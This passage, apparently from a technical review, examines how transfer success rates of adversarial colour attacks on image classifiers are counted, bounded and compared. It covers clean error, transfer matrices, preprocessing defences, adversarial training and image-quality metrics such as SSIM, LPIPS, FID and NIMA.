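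The definition of "untargeted" can also change the count. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) considers images that both models put in the same class before the attack. It calls transfer targeted if the attack makes both models predict the same wrong class, and untargeted if they predict different wrong classes. Most papers would count both as untargeted successes.

### Bounds on the conditional rate

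Many papers report only totals, not results for each image. Readers can still calculate a range for the conditional rate from the clean error and the raw error rate.

Let $w$ be the share of all images that the target mislabels both before and after the attack. The attack caused the remaining errors, $a - w$. All of these come from the share $1 - e$ that the target first had right, so

$$c = \frac{a - w}{1 - e}.$$

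The share $w$ is at least 0 and at most $e$. Substituting these two extremes gives

$$\frac{a - e}{1 - e} \;\leq\; c \;\leq\; \frac{a}{1 - e}.$$

If the lower bound is negative, 0 takes its place, and if the upper bound exceeds 1, 1 does.

The conditional rate equals the lower bound if every image misclassified before the attack is still misclassified after it. It reaches the upper bound only if the attack corrects all of those errors. In the invented test, the bounds are 17.8% and 28.9%, and the true value is 20%. Real values probably also tend to lie near the lower bound, since an attack built to cause errors should rarely correct them.

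Before any capping, the bounds are $e/(1-e)$ apart, where $e$ is the target's clean error. The gap is about 6 percentage points when the clean error is 5.8% and 24 points when it is 19.2%.

Unlike $a$, the change-of-prediction rate $f$ includes images that the attack corrects and leaves out images that keep the same wrong label. The classifier gets both groups wrong before the attack, so $f$ and $a$ can differ by at most the clean error $e$.

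### A worked case: ResNet-18 to DeiT-S

Yuan and colleagues made adversarial images on ResNet-18 and tested them on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). They reported success rates of 5.8% for clean images, 9.1% for ACE and 32.8% for their own method, Natural Color Fool.

The paper calls these figures attack success rates and does not specify which images they cover, but the row for clean images suggests that they are raw error rates. That row ranges from 5.8% to 19.2% across the nine target models. It would be all zeros under the conditional rate or the change-of-prediction rate, because a model's prediction does not change when the image is unmodified. Yuan and colleagues' formal condition for success, $F(x') \neq y$, also does not require the model to have classified the original image correctly.

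On 1,000 images, DeiT-S made 58 mistakes without any attack, 91 under ACE and 328 under Natural Color Fool. ACE therefore added 33 mistakes and Natural Color Fool added 270, which is 8.2 times as many. Dividing 328 by 91 would make Natural Color Fool look only 3.6 times as effective, because that ratio includes the 58 mistakes made without an attack in both totals.

| | Clean | ACE | Natural Color Fool | Ratio of the two attacks |
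|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate | 5.8% | 9.1% | 32.8% | 3.6 |
| Added errors, in points | 0 | 3.3 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Conditional rate, lower bound | 0% | 3.5% | 28.7% | 8.2 |
| Conditional rate, upper bound | 0% | 9.7% | 34.8% | 3.6 |

The ratio of the two attacks' conditional rates could be as low as 3.0 or as high as 9.9 if one rate is at the bottom of its range and the other is at the top. A value near 8.2 is the most plausible, because that is the ratio if DeiT-S keeps getting the same 58 images wrong.

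Subtracting the clean error changes the ratio between the attacks' error rates but not the difference, which is 23.7 points either way. Yuan and colleagues report that their attack beats earlier ones by 15.0% to 32.9% on average. These figures are differences between rates, so the clean error does not inflate them.

### One pair of models in three papers

The ACE, AdvCF and Natural Color Fool papers all test attacks from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 on the ImageNet-compatible dataset. Their success rates, in percent, are:

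| Attack | Zhao and colleagues, ACE paper | Zhao and colleagues, AdvCF paper | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 16.42 | – | 15.5 |
| AdvCF | – | 35.8 | – |
| ReColorAdv | 4.50 or 15.64 | 36.8 | 15.9 |
| cAdv | 11.25 | 31.2 | 20.8 |
| ColorFool | – | 41.6 | 25.3 |
| Images counted | Those on which both models agree | Not stated | All |

Yuan and colleagues' test probably didn't replicate ACE's original result, although the two reported rates are similar. ResNet-50 already mislabels 7.5% of the clean images in that test, and ACE raised this by only 8.0 points, to 15.5%. The conditional rate, which counts only images ResNet-50 labeled correctly before the attack, therefore lies between 8.6% and 16.8%. To match the original paper's 16.4%, ACE would have had to correct nearly all of ResNet-50's mistakes on the clean images. A rate of around 9% or 10% is more likely, which would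 make ACE little more than half as effective as first reported. This comparison is rough because the ACE paper counts a different set of images.

AdvCF's 35.8% success rate is more than twice ACE's 16.4%, and the papers' different ways of counting cannot explain the whole gap. Even if ResNet-50 had changed its prediction on all 111 images that the ACE paper leaves out, ACE's rate over all 1,000 images would be 25.7%, still ten points lower than AdvCF's. If the two papers used the same models, the remaining gap must come from differences between the attacks. AdvCF replaces ACE's penalty with a loose bound on the curve and takes 100 steps, while ACE takes up to 500.

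ReColorAdv varies even more, from 4.5% to 36.8%. In the ACE paper, the lower figure is for a colour limit of 16/255 and the higher one for 51/255. For the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues loosened the limits on the rival attacks until they transferred about as well as AdvCF, while Yuan and colleagues used each attack's default settings. cAdv transfers better than ReColorAdv in Yuan and colleagues' test but worse in the AdvCF paper. To identify a result, a reader therefore needs the attack's settings and the way success was counted, as well as the attack's name and the pair of models.

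### Why does Inception-v3's clean accuracy differ?

Inception-v3 seems to make about four times as many mistakes in one paper as in another on the same 1,000 clean photographs. The AdvCF paper reports 95.1% accuracy on the originals, or 4.9% error, in a table about Instagram filters. The table's caption does not name the model, but Inception-v3 is the paper's default. Yuan and colleagues report a clean error of 19.2% for Inception-v3.

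The models may have had different weights, the parameters a network learns in training. Yuan and colleagues took the weights for their ordinary convolutional networks from the official PyTorch collection. They also tested an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, and took its weights from another source. That version mislabels only 7.7% of the clean images, which is odd because adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy. In the AdvCF paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, for example, it cut accuracy from 95.6% to about 87%.

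Resizing could also be responsible. Inception-v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while ResNets usually take 224 by 224. Feeding every model the smaller size would put Inception-v3 at a disadvantage. Inception-v3 has the highest clean error of the nine models in Yuan and colleagues' table, higher even than ResNet-18, which is normally less accurate. Their description of the experiments does not mention input size, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

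The discrepancy also matters when Inception-v3 is the surrogate, because that model mislabelled 192 of the images before any attack. With $\kappa = 0$, ACE's margin loss is already at its minimum for these images, so changing them cannot lower it. An unchanged image adds to the raw error only if the target model already misclassified it. This may partly explain why ACE looks weaker in Yuan and colleagues' test.

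### Images that have no original

The digits that Song and colleagues synthesised have no clean version, so there is no earlier prediction to compare with and no set $\mathcal{C}_T$. The true label comes from the online workers' majority vote, and Song and colleagues kept only the images that passed it. All of these images had fooled the surrogate, so the published transfer rates are a version of $u$:

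$$u = \frac{\text{number of approved images that } T \text{ mislabels}}{\text{number of approved images}}.$$

The highest transfer rate was 22.9%, on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. In a second version of the attack, Song and colleagues also tuned noise added to each pixel, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest rate rose to 37.0%, on a different classifier with such a guarantee, but the rate on the first classifier fell slightly, to 21.9%.

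The paper's introduction describes the 37.0% result as a drop in accuracy of 35.2 points, from 98.2% on ordinary digits to 63.0%. Unlike in the calculation of added errors for DeiT-S, these two accuracies come from different images. The bounds on $c$ therefore do not apply, because they need the clean and raw error on the same set. Some of the drop may occur simply because the digits are synthetic, so a better baseline would be the target's error on digits from the same generator without any adversarial search.

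Removing the rejected images also raises the rate. About 85% of the generated images passed the vote, so the highest rates per generated image are roughly 20% without noise and 31% with it. Mistakes by the voters probably matter less, because the majority vote matched the known label on 99.6% of ordinary digits, although people may do worse on synthetic digits.

### Sampling error

A test on 1,000 photographs is a sample, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different rate. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images, the usual 95% margin of error is about

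$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A transfer success rate of 30% measured on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. On 500 images, the number Gupta and colleagues used, the margin is 4.0 points. Conditional rates have wider margins than a paper's full sample size suggests, because they are calculated on only some of the images.

When two attacks are tested on the same photographs, the margins of error on their separate success rates are a poor way to compare them. For example, attack A might fool the target on 300 of 1,000 photographs and attack B on 330. If these were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points, and a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance. But many photographs are easy or hard for both attacks, and these don't show which attack is better.

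A paired test uses only the images on which the attacks differ. If $n_A$ images fool the target only under attack A and $n_B$ only under attack B, McNemar's test computes

$$\frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B}.$$

A value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time if the attacks were equally good. With $n_A = 10$ and $n_B = 40$, the value is 18, which is strong evidence that B is better. With $n_A = 150$ and $n_B = 180$, it is 2.7, below that threshold. The totals are 300 and 330 in both cases, so others can run this test only if researchers publish the result for each image.

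Sometimes the total success counts are enough to judge whether a difference is likely to be chance. On DeiT-S, the outcomes of Natural Color Fool and ACE can differ on at most 328 + 91 = 419 images, so McNemar's statistic is at least 134. Comparing ACE with no attack gives at least 7.3, so even ACE's small effect is unlikely to be chance. By contrast, ColorFool's 9.2% on the same target differs from ACE's 9.1% by a single image.

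The ratio of 8.2 is much less certain than the difference. If DeiT-S still misclassified every image it originally got wrong, ACE caused 33 new mistakes, plus or minus about 11. That uncertainty alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 12.

None of these margins covers the choice of models. Mamede and colleagues account for this by treating their 60 detectors as a sample too. They leave out one detector at a time, both as surrogate and as target, recalculate the result, and use the variation to estimate the error. Because they run 19 tests, they also apply Holm's correction, which raises the standard of evidence for each test to limit the risk of a false positive. They separately report an oracle rate, which counts an image if a version from any eligible surrogate succeeds.

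## Which target models are tested, and how much does the choice matter?

In AdvCF's transfer tests, the success rate changed by 22 to 54 percentage points across targets with the surrogate fixed, compared with 2 to 11 points across surrogates with the target fixed. Readers can therefore learn little about an attack from a single transfer rate unless they know the target.

### AdvCF's transfer matrix

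Zhao and colleagues ran AdvCF on each of five convolutional networks, then tested the resulting images on all five. Convolutional networks build up their predictions from small local patterns, and these five designs date from 2012 to 2017. This transfer matrix shows success rates in percent, with surrogates in the rows and targets in the columns, so the diagonal holds the white-box results.

| Surrogate | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
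|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.5 | 37.8 | 26.6 | 23.7 | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 71.0 | 96.8 | 34.7 | 33.1 | 17.2 |
| VGG-19 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 95.7 | 31.6 | 16.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 69.4 | 46.8 | 34.3 | 94.9 | 15.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 30.3 | 88.7 |
| Mean of the other four surrogates | 67.6 | 40.3 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 16.2 |

Images made on Inception-v3 fool AlexNet 62.1% of the time, but images made on AlexNet fool Inception-v3 only 15.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that images transfer more easily from a complex architecture to a simple one than the other way round.

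The columns suggest a simpler explanation, that AlexNet is easy to fool and Inception-v3 is hard to fool whichever surrogate is used. The two hardly differ as surrogates. On the three targets they share, images made with AlexNet succeed 29.4% of the time on average, and those made with Inception-v3 succeed 31.9% of the time. AlexNet is the slightly better surrogate against ResNet-50.

The AlexNet figures probably leave out images that AlexNet already had wrong, or count changes in its prediction. If so, the column reflects a real sensitivity to colour, whereas raw error rates would be inflated by AlexNet's many mistakes on unmodified photographs. In the ACE paper, Inception-v3 and AlexNet seem to have agreed on 625 of the 1,000 photographs. Inception-v3 labels 951 correctly, so AlexNet can be right on at most those 625 plus the 49 that Inception-v3 gets wrong, which makes its clean error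 at least 32.6%. Yet DDN, a norm-bounded attack in the AdvCF experiments, has a success rate of only 25.9% on AlexNet. If that were a raw error rate, DDN would have had to correct dozens of AlexNet's mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on four networks that recognise types of scene, using 600 photographs. AlexNet was again the easiest target, with attack success rates of 76.5% to 79.1%. The average over all pairs of different models was 58.2%, compared with 37.0% for the object classifiers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scene classifiers are less confident because different scenes have so much in common. The two tests also used partly different networks, so the difference in task may not explain the whole gap.

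### How one target can reverse a ranking

Many papers summarise transfer as an average over targets, and one unusual target can change which attack ranks first. The next table shows the average success rates of six attacks with Inception-v3 as the source model, first over all four targets and then without AlexNet. Zhao and colleagues tuned the attacks to transfer about equally well, so the table does not show which is best.

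| Attack | Type | Four targets | Without AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | Colour | 41.9 | 32.7 |
| ReColorAdv | Colour | 40.2 | 34.7 |
| AdvCF | Colour | 39.5 | 31.9 |
| cAdv | Colour | 38.6 | 31.9 |
| I-FGSM | Norm-bounded | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| DDN | Norm-bounded | 32.9 | 35.3 |

Averaged over all four targets, every colour attack beats both norm-bounded attacks. If AlexNet is excluded, both norm-bounded attacks beat every colour attack, although one of the gaps is only 0.1 points. Colour attacks fool AlexNet 56.5% to 69.6% of the time, while the two norm-bounded attacks succeed only 30.1% and 25.9% of the time, their lowest rates on any of the four targets. An average over these targets therefore favours colour attacks, but an average over other networks might not.

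Including the surrogate in the average causes a similar problem. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares norm-bounded attacks on 13 models and defences, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. Across all 13, the average success rate is 30.3% for FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and 31.4% for I-FGS²M, a multi-step variant. I-FGS²M fools the surrogate almost every time, while FGSM does so about half the time. Without the surrogate, FGSM averages 28.7% and I-FGS²M averages 25.7%, so the single-step attack transfers better.

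### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The two main families of image classifier are convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first and larger areas later, and vision transformers, which can relate distant patches from the start. An attack may do well on one family and badly on the other, in which case its average success rate depends on how many models of each the researcher included.

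Yuan and colleagues used Natural Color Fool to generate adversarial images on ResNet-18, then tested them on five other convolutional networks and three transformers. The average error was 63.0% for the convolutional networks and 47.0% for the transformers. Error on clean images was about 11% to 12% in both groups, so it does not explain the difference. The average over all eight targets was 57.0%, but the same attack would have averaged 53.0% on three convolutional networks and five transformers with the same group averages.

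The gap also appears with norm-bounded attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the MI-FGSM attack, run on ResNet-50, succeeds on an average of 49.6% of images against three other convolutional networks and 22.8% against four transformers. GRA, a stronger attack, reaches 83.3% and 63.0%.

Transformers can remain harder to fool even when the images are made on a transformer. When Yuan and colleagues used the transformer ViT-S as the surrogate, Natural Color Fool produced 55.8% error on three convolutional networks but only 38.3% on five other transformers. ViT-B, the closest relative of ViT-S, was an exception at 62.7%. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) similarly describes transformers as the better surrogates and the harder targets for images made on convolutional networks.

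In other results, convolutional networks are instead harder to fool than transformers. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) reports that attacks designed for transformers become notably weaker against convolutional targets. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports black-box success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% for transformers and 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks. In that study, Inception-v3 was the most transferable convolutional network and ResNet-50 the most resistant, whereas Inception-v3 was the hardest target for AdvCF. Neither family is harder to fool in general, so a study needs to report results for each separately.

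Even separate averages can hide large differences between models. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, ColorFool images made on ResNet-18 raised the error of ViT-S by 22.2 points and that of DeiT-S by 3.4 points, the largest and smallest increases among the eight unseen targets. Both are transformers with nearly the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from how they were trained. A colour attack's measured success on transformers could therefore be high or low depending on which of these two a paper uses.

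### Targets in newer studies

The standard targets have changed slowly. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark still uses VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, along with ResNet-50. It adds four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. AdvCF's matrix has no transformers, so it gives no direct evidence about half of the benchmark's undefended models.

A model's name does not fully identify the target either. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a widely used collection of pretrained models, has updated its ResNets with versions trained on more heavily altered images. They say the new versions are more robust and recommend using them. A success rate on an older ResNet-50 may therefore overstate how well the same attack works on the current version.

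They also recommend saving attacked images as ordinary PNG or JPG files before testing them. Some studies instead give the target model the attack program's exact decimal values, which these files cannot store. Rounding to whole brightness levels changes a value by at most half a level, which should matter little for a filter that shifts colours by tens of levels but could matter more for a faint pixel pattern.

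A few studies now target vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text. In *TRAIL*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a diffusion-based unrestricted attack and believe they are the first to explore transfer to vision-language models trained on large-scale data.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes tests on commercial systems. Two earlier attacks, Attack-Bard and VT-Attack, succeed against OpenAI's GPT-4o 45.7% and 64.3% of the time, and the paper reports higher success for its own method. These rates are not comparable with those in AdvCF's matrix, because the attacks target a model's image encoder and do not use colour filters. The systems also answer in sentences, so success is not measured by a wrong ImageNet label.

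Zhao et al. and Yuan et al. tested their filters only on public models, most of them trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the surrogates. A commercial classifier may have been trained on different photographs and use different categories, and the published matrices don't measure how much that would reduce transfer.

### What if the attacker has many surrogates?

A transfer matrix gives results for one surrogate at a time. An attacker with several surrogates could use each to make a different version of the same image. The oracle rate of Mamede and colleagues assumes a perfect choice among these versions, so it is an upper bound on the attacker's success with them.

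Let $\mathcal{S}_T$ be the surrogates allowed for target $T$, and let $x'_{i,S,A}$ be the version of image $i$ made on surrogate $S$ with attack $A$. As with the conditional success rate, only images that $T$ first labelled correctly count:

$$o = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_T|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}_T} \mathbf{1}\big[T(x'_{i,S,A}) \neq y_i \text{ for at least one } S \in \mathcal{S}_T \text{ and one } A\big].$$

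Because the surrogate is chosen separately for each image, the successful versions of two photographs may come from different surrogates. The oracle rate can therefore be much higher than the success rate of the best single surrogate.

Mamede and colleagues built their 60 deepfake detectors from six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. On each detector, they attacked 2,000 fake faces with two norm-bounded methods, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks, while CW-EOT minimises a margin loss averaged over small random rotations, shifts and other changes. An attack succeeded if the target classified the fake face as genuine.

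The self-excluding oracle can use every detector except the target. That gives it 59 surrogates and, with both attacks, 118 versions of each image. The strict oracle also excludes surrogates that have the target's architecture or whose training data contains all the fake images the target was trained on. This leaves 30 surrogates for a target trained on one kind of fake and 40 for a target trained on all four.

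| Mean success rate, in percent | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single surrogate | 7.2 | 19.5 | – |
| Strict oracle | 29.7 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
| Self-excluding oracle | 91.9 | 90.0 | 96.4 |

Some of the increase comes from having many attempts. If each of 59 surrogates independently succeeded on 7.2% of images, at least one would succeed on about 99% of them. A self-excluding rate of 91.9% for AutoAttack is therefore not surprising. Oracle rates are comparable only between surrogate collections of similar size.

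With 30 surrogates, the same rough calculation gives 89%, but AutoAttack's strict rate was only 29.7%. The number of attempts therefore does not explain the drop, and banning similar surrogates must have removed many of the versions that worked.

Mamede and colleagues describe these rates as upper bounds rather than expected performance, because an attacker who gets no feedback from the target cannot know which version to submit. An attacker who can submit every version and see the results could reach these rates, but that would no longer be a single-submission transfer attack. The detectors were also fairly weak on mixed kinds of fakes and choose between only two labels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers.

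Oracle rates would still add information to AdvCF's matrix. The best single surrogate for Inception-v3 is ResNet-50, at 17.2%, barely above the four-surrogate average of 16.2%. The self-excluding oracle rate for Inception-v3 is also 17.2% if all four surrogates fool it on the same photographs, but it rises to 64.9%, the sum of their rates, if they fool it on entirely different ones. Only the results for individual images can show which figure is closer to the truth.

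The strict oracle would need adapting because it bans shared training data, and all five of AdvCF's object classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which would leave no surrogates. A useful version would need classifiers trained on separate sets of photographs. This would also be closer to an attack on a company's private model.

### Defences that alter the image first

Some defences change an image before it reaches the classifier to try to remove whatever the attacker added. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail. Yuan and colleagues placed several such defences in front of VGG-19 and tested them against colour attacks made on Inception-v3.

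Under Natural Color Fool, the error was 57.7% without a defence and 62.6% with JPEG compression. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this and other defences can boost the attack. However, compression also raised VGG-19's clean error from 11.4% to 17.4%. The attack added 46.3 points of error without compression and 45.2 points with it, so a more cautious conclusion is that JPEG made almost no difference. Subtracting the clean error in the same way gives these added errors, in percentage points, for all six attacks:

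| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Adversarial Examples | 34.4 | 35.3 | 6.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| cAdv | 12.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| ColorFool | 20.4 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
| ACE | 12.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 46.3 | 45.2 | 11.2 |

JPEG compression does not noticeably weaken any of these attacks, presumably because a broad colour change survives the loss of fine detail. Two neural-network defences did no better against Natural Color Fool. The attack still added 45.3 points of error against ComDefend, which compresses the image, and 49.4 against NRP, which tries to clean it.

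Converting the image to greyscale works much better because it removes most of what a colour attack changed. Natural Color Fool still leaves an error of 37.9%, compared with a clean error of 26.7%, because new colours can also change the brightness. cAdv, which keeps the original lightness, loses nearly all of its effect, while ReColorAdv, which changes brightness more than colour, keeps about nine-tenths.

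Converting images to greyscale as a defence reduces VGG-19's error under Natural Color Fool by 19.8 points, but raises its error on clean images from 11.4% to 26.7%. On these figures, the conversion would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 44% of incoming images were attacked. A classifier trained on greyscale photographs might do better, but the test used an ordinary VGG-19.

Zhao and colleagues ran similar tests and measured the share of successful adversarial images that still fooled the target after a transformation. They tried strong JPEG compression, median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood), random resizing with padding, and greyscale conversion. The four colour attacks withstood the first three better than did the two norm-bounded attacks, I-FGSM and DDN, which were especially vulnerable to compression and median filtering.

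Greyscale conversion again hurt the colour attacks most, and of these ReColorAdv resisted it best. Zhao and colleagues judged AdvCF the most robust attack overall. That ranking depends on the mix of defences, since three of the four transformations mainly remove fine detail. Their measure also does not separate mistakes caused by the attack from those caused by the transformation alone, which matters most for greyscale.

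The two papers use different measures, but both find that a defence designed to remove fine pixel noise generally does little against a smooth change of colour.

### Targets trained on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the image. The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Zhao and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, once with norm-bounded I-FGSM images and once with AdvCF images. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, and higher accuracy means a more successful defence.

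| Model | Unmodified images | I-FGSM | AdvCF | ColorFool | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 95.6 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| Norm-bounded training | 86.7 | 49.6 | 16.5 | 0.7 | 20.1 |
| Colour-filter training | 87.2 | 5.5 | 54.0 | 42.4 | 8.5 |

Each kind of training mainly protects against its own kind of attack. Norm-bounded training reduced the model's accuracy on ColorFool images from 7.4% to 0.7%. Training on AdvCF images raised it to 42.4%, without using any ColorFool images.

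ReColorAdv is the only colour attack against which norm-bounded training helps more than colour-filter training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ReColorAdv's more localised changes. Colour-filter training used AdvCF curves with 64 pieces and a parameter bound of 8, and the model's accuracy fell when the AdvCF attacker used more pieces or a looser bound.

Each attack ran directly on the defended model, so these figures do not measure transfer. Attacks made on a separate surrogate would probably succeed less often, so the accuracies may understate how well the training protects against transferred images.

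Yuan and colleagues measure transfer to adversarially trained targets, but only to models trained on norm-bounded attacks. Natural Color Fool images made using an ordinary Inception-v3 raised the error of an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 7.7% to 32.6%, and that of ResNeXt-DA, an adversarially trained model that also suppresses noise in its internal signals, from 19.8% to 60.1%. Neither paper tests whether colour attacks transfer to a model trained on colour-filtered images.

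## How are attacks compared when no norm limits the change?

A stronger edit usually transfers more, so a transfer rate means little unless the reader knows what the edit did to the picture. Under a norm limit, a higher success rate suggests a better attack because every attacker has the same maximum change, but filter-based attacks share no such limit. In the ACE paper, Zhao and colleagues more than tripled ReColorAdv's success on ResNet-50, mostly by loosening its colour limit. ACE looks far better than ReColorAdv or about equal to it, depending on which version of ReColorAdv is used for the comparison.

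A fair comparison needs a measure of how much each attack degrades the image's appearance. It must then hold either that degradation or the success rate constant while comparing the other.

### Pixel distances

Researchers can still report the norm of a change when the attack doesn't limit it. Zhao and colleagues did so in the ACE paper for attacks made on Inception-v3. FGSM is the basic norm-bounded attack with a single step, and BIM repeats that step. C&W, from Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small $L_2$ change that makes the model misclassify the image.

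| Attack | Largest pixel change (0 to 255) | $L_2$ distance | Success on ResNet-50, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| BIM | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| C&W | 15.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| ReColorAdv, tight limit | 64.0 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| ReColorAdv, loose limit | 97.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 |
| cAdv | 116.2 | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| ACE | 46.0 | 40.6 | 16.4 |

Zhao and colleagues note that ACE has the smallest maximum change among the colour attacks, and take this as a sign that it avoids excessive local colour changes. In the $L_2$ column, however, ACE's distance is about twice that of cAdv. Both attacks alter a little over 40% of the pixels. The rankings differ because ACE's changes are larger on average, while cAdv's include some extreme ones. Neither norm measures how odd an image looks to a viewer.

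### Similarity to the original

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images by their average brightness, their contrast and how closely their patterns agree. For a window with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_{x'}$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_{x'}^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$,

$$\text{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}.$$

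The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by values near zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average of its window scores.

SSIM can penalize a small noise pattern more than a larger change made by a filter. Suppose a smooth patch of wall has a mean brightness of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The four-piece curve from the earlier worked example lowers every value in this patch by 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255. The texture stays the same, so only the brightness term changes, and with the usual constants SSIM is 0.96. If a norm-bounded attack instead moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, the mean stays at 0.4, but the noise is stronger than the wall's faint texture and SSIM falls to about 0.63.

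SSIM penalises grain on smooth surfaces, which people do notice, but this also favours attacks that use filters. Many programs compute SSIM on greyscale copies of the images, where a red umbrella and a green one of equal brightness are identical. cAdv keeps the original lightness, so its images could score close to 1 on greyscale SSIM however strange their colours are.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs the original and altered images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their internal features. The feature weights were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A lower score means greater similarity. LPIPS responds to colour and tracks human judgement better than pixel distances do.

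The network inside LPIPS is an image classifier, commonly AlexNet or VGG. An edit that fools AlexNet has to change AlexNet's features in at least one layer. An attack may therefore get a worse LPIPS score partly because it transfers well, even if viewers see nothing unusual.

A more basic limitation of SSIM and LPIPS is that both compare the adversarial image with the original. For unrestricted attacks, they therefore measure how much the image changed, and only indirectly how natural it looks. An attack that turns a red blanket blue scores worse than one that leaves the blanket alone, even though the blue blanket looks natural to someone who hasn't seen the original.

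### Distance between sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) doesn't compare each image with its own original. It extracts features from a whole set of attacked images and a whole set of clean ones, then compares the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu - \mu'\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big).$$

A score of zero means that the two sets have the same statistics. The blue blanket adds little to the score if the clean photographs also contain blue blankets, so this measure is closer to what "natural" is supposed to mean.

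An average over the set can hide a few very bad images, though. FID also doesn't use labels, so it would hardly change if an attack turned every dog in the set into a cat and every cat into a dog.

FID has two technical problems that affect transfer studies in particular. Its standard features come from Inception-v3, which is also the usual surrogate in the ACE and AdvCF experiments, so the attack optimizes its images against the same network that FID uses to score them. FID also estimates a covariance matrix for 2,048 features. The 1,000 images of the ImageNet-compatible dataset are too few to estimate this matrix fully, so the score depends heavily on the sample size.

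### Quality scores without a reference

Neural Image Assessment (NIMA) needs neither an original nor a comparison set. It is a neural network trained on photographs that people had rated, and it predicts how raters would distribute their scores from 1 to 10. The published figure is the mean of that distribution. Yuan and colleagues followed the ColorFool paper in using NIMA and reported these averages:

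| Images | NIMA (technical) | NIMA (aesthetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.033 | 4.457 |
| cAdv | 4.718 | 4.220 |
| ReColorAdv | 4.886 | 4.117 |
| ColorFool | 4.918 | 4.439 |
| Semantic Adversarial Examples | 4.924 | 4.326 |
| Natural Color Fool | 4.939 | 4.360 |
| ACE | 5.008 | 4.328 |

Images altered by Natural Color Fool score 0.094 lower than clean images on the technical score and 0.097 lower on the aesthetic one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attack does not destroy the images' perceptual quality, which seems right for sharpness, exposure and general appeal.

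A good NIMA score is weak evidence that an image looks natural enough to avoid a viewer's suspicion. Semantic Adversarial Examples shifts hues at random, which can turn a person blue, yet its images score only 0.015 lower than Natural Color Fool's on NIMA's technical scale, and higher than those of ReColorAdv and cAdv.

The score is even less informative about whether an image still fits its label, because NIMA never receives the label. For example, ImageNet has a category for Granny Smith apples, which are green. If an attack turned one a rich, even red, its NIMA score might well rise, but a person would no longer call it a Granny Smith, and a classifier that rejected the label would be right. The same problem can occur with goldfinches, lemons and oranges. Colour attacks are the most likely to produce such images, and counting them as successes inflates the transfer rate.

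There is also some doubt about which column is the technical score and which is the aesthetic score, because Yuan and colleagues seem to have reversed their descriptions of the two models' training data. They describe the technical model as trained on AVA, a collection of photographs rated for aesthetics, and the aesthetic model as trained on TID2013, a set of images with artificial distortions.

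NIMA is also easy to fool. In the AdvCF paper, Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 photographs with high human ratings and attacked NIMA itself to push its score below 5. Two norm-bounded attacks, I-FGSM and DDN, succeeded on every image, even when I-FGSM could change each pixel by only one level. Ordinary Instagram filters succeeded on fewer than 2% of the images, and AdvCF succeeded on 25.6% and 39.3% when guided towards the same filter styles. NIMA is fairly stable under smooth colour changes, but its score can fall below 5 without any visible change to the image. An attacker could presumably raise the score as well, so it is not a useful measure for attacks that include NIMA in their objective.

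### Asking people

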